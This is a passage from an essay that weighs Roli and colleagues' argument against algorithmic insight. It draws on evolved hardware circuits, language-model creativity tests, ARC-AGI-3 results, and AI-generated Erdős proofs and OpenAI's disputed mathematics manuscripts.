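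The remaining disagreement is about time. Suppose the robot can perform 1,000 different actions, and the nut opens only after three particular ones in the right order. If the robot learns after each step whether it chose correctly, it needs about 3,000 tries on average. If it learns only at the end, it needs to try about a billion sequences. This is a serious obstacle, but a crow or a person in the same position gets no more feedback than the robot, so all three need some way to narrow the choice. If past experience leaves ten plausible actions at each step, there are only 1,000 sequences to try.

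Roli and colleagues say that organisms narrow the choice through insight, which they distinguish from deduction, induction and abduction (reasoning back to a likely cause). Someone who infers from many black ravens that all ravens are black already has the categories "raven" and "black", so this kind of induction supplies no new ones. But this example doesn't show that a learner given raw images couldn't form its own categories.

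They also compare a program to a box of Lego, which allows a vast number of combinations, all determined by how the bricks fit together. With sticky tape and a cutter, a child can make pieces of any shape, and nobody can list the results. But a program can control the cutter without a list of shapes, because it only needs a list of movements.

### Memory and hidden assumptions

According to Roli and colleagues, an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, even if chance plays a part, whereas an organism's actions also come from the history of its own organisation. Some readers have objected that learning systems have such a history too. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a language model without anyone giving it a list of uses for screwdrivers. Those numbers affect everything the model does later, and it can also draw on the earlier part of a conversation.

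The objection seems right. Even a lift's response depends on its history, since the button for the third floor sends it up from the first floor and down from the fifth. If "inputs" includes everything that has ever happened to the machine, then an organism's inheritance and experience should count as inputs too. Roli and colleagues could still say that an organism builds and repairs itself, which a language model doesn't. That difference is real, but it doesn't imply that the model can't find a new use for a screwdriver.

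They anticipated part of this objection. They accept that nobody writes out a learning system's categories, but say that the training data and the algorithm supply them implicitly, and that the designers choose the measure of success. Designers usually do choose that measure, but it sets only the goal. An engineer who rewards a robot for opening coconuts has not specified how the robot should open them.

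The word "implicitly" is a bigger problem, because if critics can call anything a program finds "implicit" afterwards, no result could count against them. For example, the rules of Life implicitly contained the knightship Sir Robin for decades before anyone found it. Roli and colleagues also consider the objection that observers may be unable to tell true agency from a sophisticated imitation. They call it "quite serious" and reply mainly that their account of agency explains more.

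A fair test therefore requires the experimenters to record what the designers knew and what the training data contained, and to stop changing the program before the test begins. They would then see whether the program succeeds by exploiting something that the designers did not know and the training data did not contain. If it did, that would refute the claim that only organisms can exploit new uses.

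### Circuits that used more than their wiring

Roli and colleagues find support in artificial life. In Avida, a computer simulation of evolution, digital organisms process "nutrients", copy themselves and sometimes evolve into parasites or predators. But they can feed only on what the programmers set up as possible food. Roli and colleagues say that all such simulations have eventually stopped producing anything more complex.

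Searches that test their candidates on real hardware have had different results. In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a chip that he could rewire by loading a string of bits. He wanted a circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. A program generated 50 random strings, loaded each one into a 10 × 10 block of cells, and measured how well the output separated the tones. It then bred new strings from the better ones, with random changes, and repeated the process for several thousand generations. Thompson gave the circuit no clock, the regular pulse that digital designers normally use for timing, yet the final circuit separated the tones almost perfectly.

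Thompson held cells at fixed values to find out which ones mattered. The circuit performed worse when he fixed certain cells that had no wired path to the output. These cells probably affected the others through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The same string worked less well on a different part of the chip.

In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described trying to evolve oscillators, circuits that generate a regularly repeating signal, from transistors and programmable switches. Some of the successful circuits picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them instead of generating a signal themselves. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

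Whether these circuits were new depends on the model. Thompson's program searched a space of 1,800-bit strings that was fixed from the start. But a standard digital model describes the chip as logic gates joined by wires, so an unconnected cell can't affect anything. The effect was outside that model, though physicists already had terms to describe it. Similarly, someone who wanted to predict Bird and Layzell's circuits would have had to start measuring radio waves, which are a good example of what Cariani calls a new observable.

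Critics of formal theories attribute these results to the physical world. The programs supplied strings of bits and a score, and nothing in them represented radio or coupling. If Bird and Layzell had tested their circuits in a simulation of ideal transistors, there would have been no signals from nearby computers to pick up. The critics are right about this, as they were about a simulation of Pask's threads, and it supports their view of Avida.

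However, Roli and colleagues say that bacteria can exploit new opportunities, and that natural selection preserves useful actions that arise by heritable variation. A bacterium doesn't represent radio or coupling either. By the standard they apply to bacteria, Thompson's program and chip together exploited an effect that nobody had listed. They can reply that Thompson chose the goal and that the chip had nothing at stake, but their prediction was about new uses. Their view would have had good evidence if searches on real chips had only ever found circuits that also worked in an ideal simulation. Their opponents can learn from Thompson's result that a program may need access to the world, as well as more computing power.

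### New uses for a brick

The Alternative Uses Task, which the psychologist J. P. Guilford developed in the 1960s, is close to Kauffman's question about screwdrivers. People taking it list as many unusual uses as they can for a common object, such as a brick. In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models Peaked?*, Jennifer Haase, Paul Hanel and Sebastian Pokutta (2025) gave the test to 14 language models, all of which did better on average than the average person. But only 0.28% of the models' answers reached the top 10% by human standards, and the same model with the same prompt could produce both dull and original answers.

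Nobody programmed these models with a list of uses, so they are further evidence against the inference from "no list" to "no algorithm". They are weaker evidence against the prediction. Every answer is a string of familiar words, so it is inside the space, like the books in Borges's library. A use that a judge finds original may also appear in the model's training text. And the scores are for written answers, so a use can score highly even if it would fail with a real brick.

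In *Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models*, Mengdi Xu and colleagues (2023) used a language model to plan the actions of real robots. In one task, a four-legged robot had to cross a gap between two sofas, and it used a surfboard as a bridge. The model worked out this plan, but the researchers could foresee it because they had put the surfboard there and programmed the robot's basic movements.

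A better experiment would let strangers choose the objects and the problem after the engineers had finished the robot. Roli and colleagues cite New Caledonian crows, which solve puzzles by improvising with tools over several steps. If robots kept failing at problems of this kind while crows and children solved them, that would support the prediction. The prediction would be wrong if a robot regularly solved them in ways that neither its engineers nor its training data had described.

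### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and must act to find out what the controls do and how to win. Humans can solve every game. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with another harness that included OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view.

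These games test something close to relevance realization, because the player isn't told which parts of the screen matter or what counts as winning. Anyone who took the March score as evidence that algorithms can't do this should accept the September scores as evidence that they can, at least in small worlds. The games are small worlds because every screen is an arrangement of coloured squares and every move comes from a short list, so the rules of a new game are novelty inside the space. Critics can add that people gave the model the task of winning, and that the rise from 62.7% to 99.9% depended on software around the model.

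The foundation could make the test harder by building new games on conventions that the earlier ones don't share. If scores fell back to near zero, that would suggest the models had learned a family of games rather than a general way of finding out what matters. Critics would find high scores harder to dismiss, especially if the designers had never seen anything like the new games.

### Open problems in mathematics

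Roli and colleagues use mathematics as an example of insight that no algorithm could supply. They cite Andrew Wiles, who compared proving Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling around in a dark room until he found the light switch. When a machine solves a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve, the result therefore bears directly on their argument.

In a controlled test, the research organisation Epoch AI gave five language models 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered significant and difficult. Each model made one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could use an offline collection of mathematics papers. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

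According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample in 15 hours for $218, and proved another in 16 hours for $247. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought Astra's total to five problems. All the attempts cost more than $220,000. Astra solved one of the five problems on all six attempts, but two of the others on only one attempt out of three.

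Nobody knew a solution to any of the problems in August, so the models couldn't have memorised one. Astra's designers did not foresee these proofs, in the plainest sense of "foresee". The failures are harder to interpret, because a model might find an argument but run out of money before it finishes translating it into Lean. Epoch AI mentions that an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem filled 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines of Lean.

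Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from one OpenAI release on 6 October of 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, produced largely by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant.

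Mathematicians have checked only part of this material. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also corrected 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, found seven relevant, and said that only one had a formal check in Lean. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the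 results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Even after a proof passes Lean's check, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). For example, Anders Hansen and colleagues found that the Lean code for an earlier OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, does not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

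The checking may soon speed up. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic, another AI company, took 11 days in September to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and said in November that it could do this in 30 hours.

All these proofs were novelty inside the space, since Lean's fixed rules already determined what counts as a proof. As with Sir Robin, there were far too many possibilities to try them all. We still need to explain how the models chose which ones to try, a step that Roli and colleagues attribute to insight.

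Critics can answer that the models only recombine existing ideas. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* discusses ten results that OpenAI announced in August. One concerns groups, a kind of algebraic structure. Astra answered a long-standing question by showing that at least one group is not sofic, meaning roughly that simpler groups can't approximate it in a certain way. But the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post about OpenAI's later work on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, finds few new ideas in a 1,147-page manuscript.

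Human mathematicians also build proofs from published ideas, so tracing a machine's proof to its sources doesn't show that people do something different. Researchers could ask specialists to trace the ideas in human and machine proofs of similar difficulty, without telling them which is which. If the specialists found many more untraceable ideas in the human proofs, critics would have evidence for a difference they have so far mostly asserted. If a model introduced a concept that mathematicians then adopted, that would be evidence against the critics. By the strict test, that concept would still be inside the space if someone could define it in Lean, but so would most concepts that mathematicians introduce.

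The October release may also bear on the claim that algorithms can't choose their own goals. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. Infobae reports that they suggested the model had posed these problems itself. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine about this and has not published the prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether the model chose the questions or, if it did, what instructions it had.
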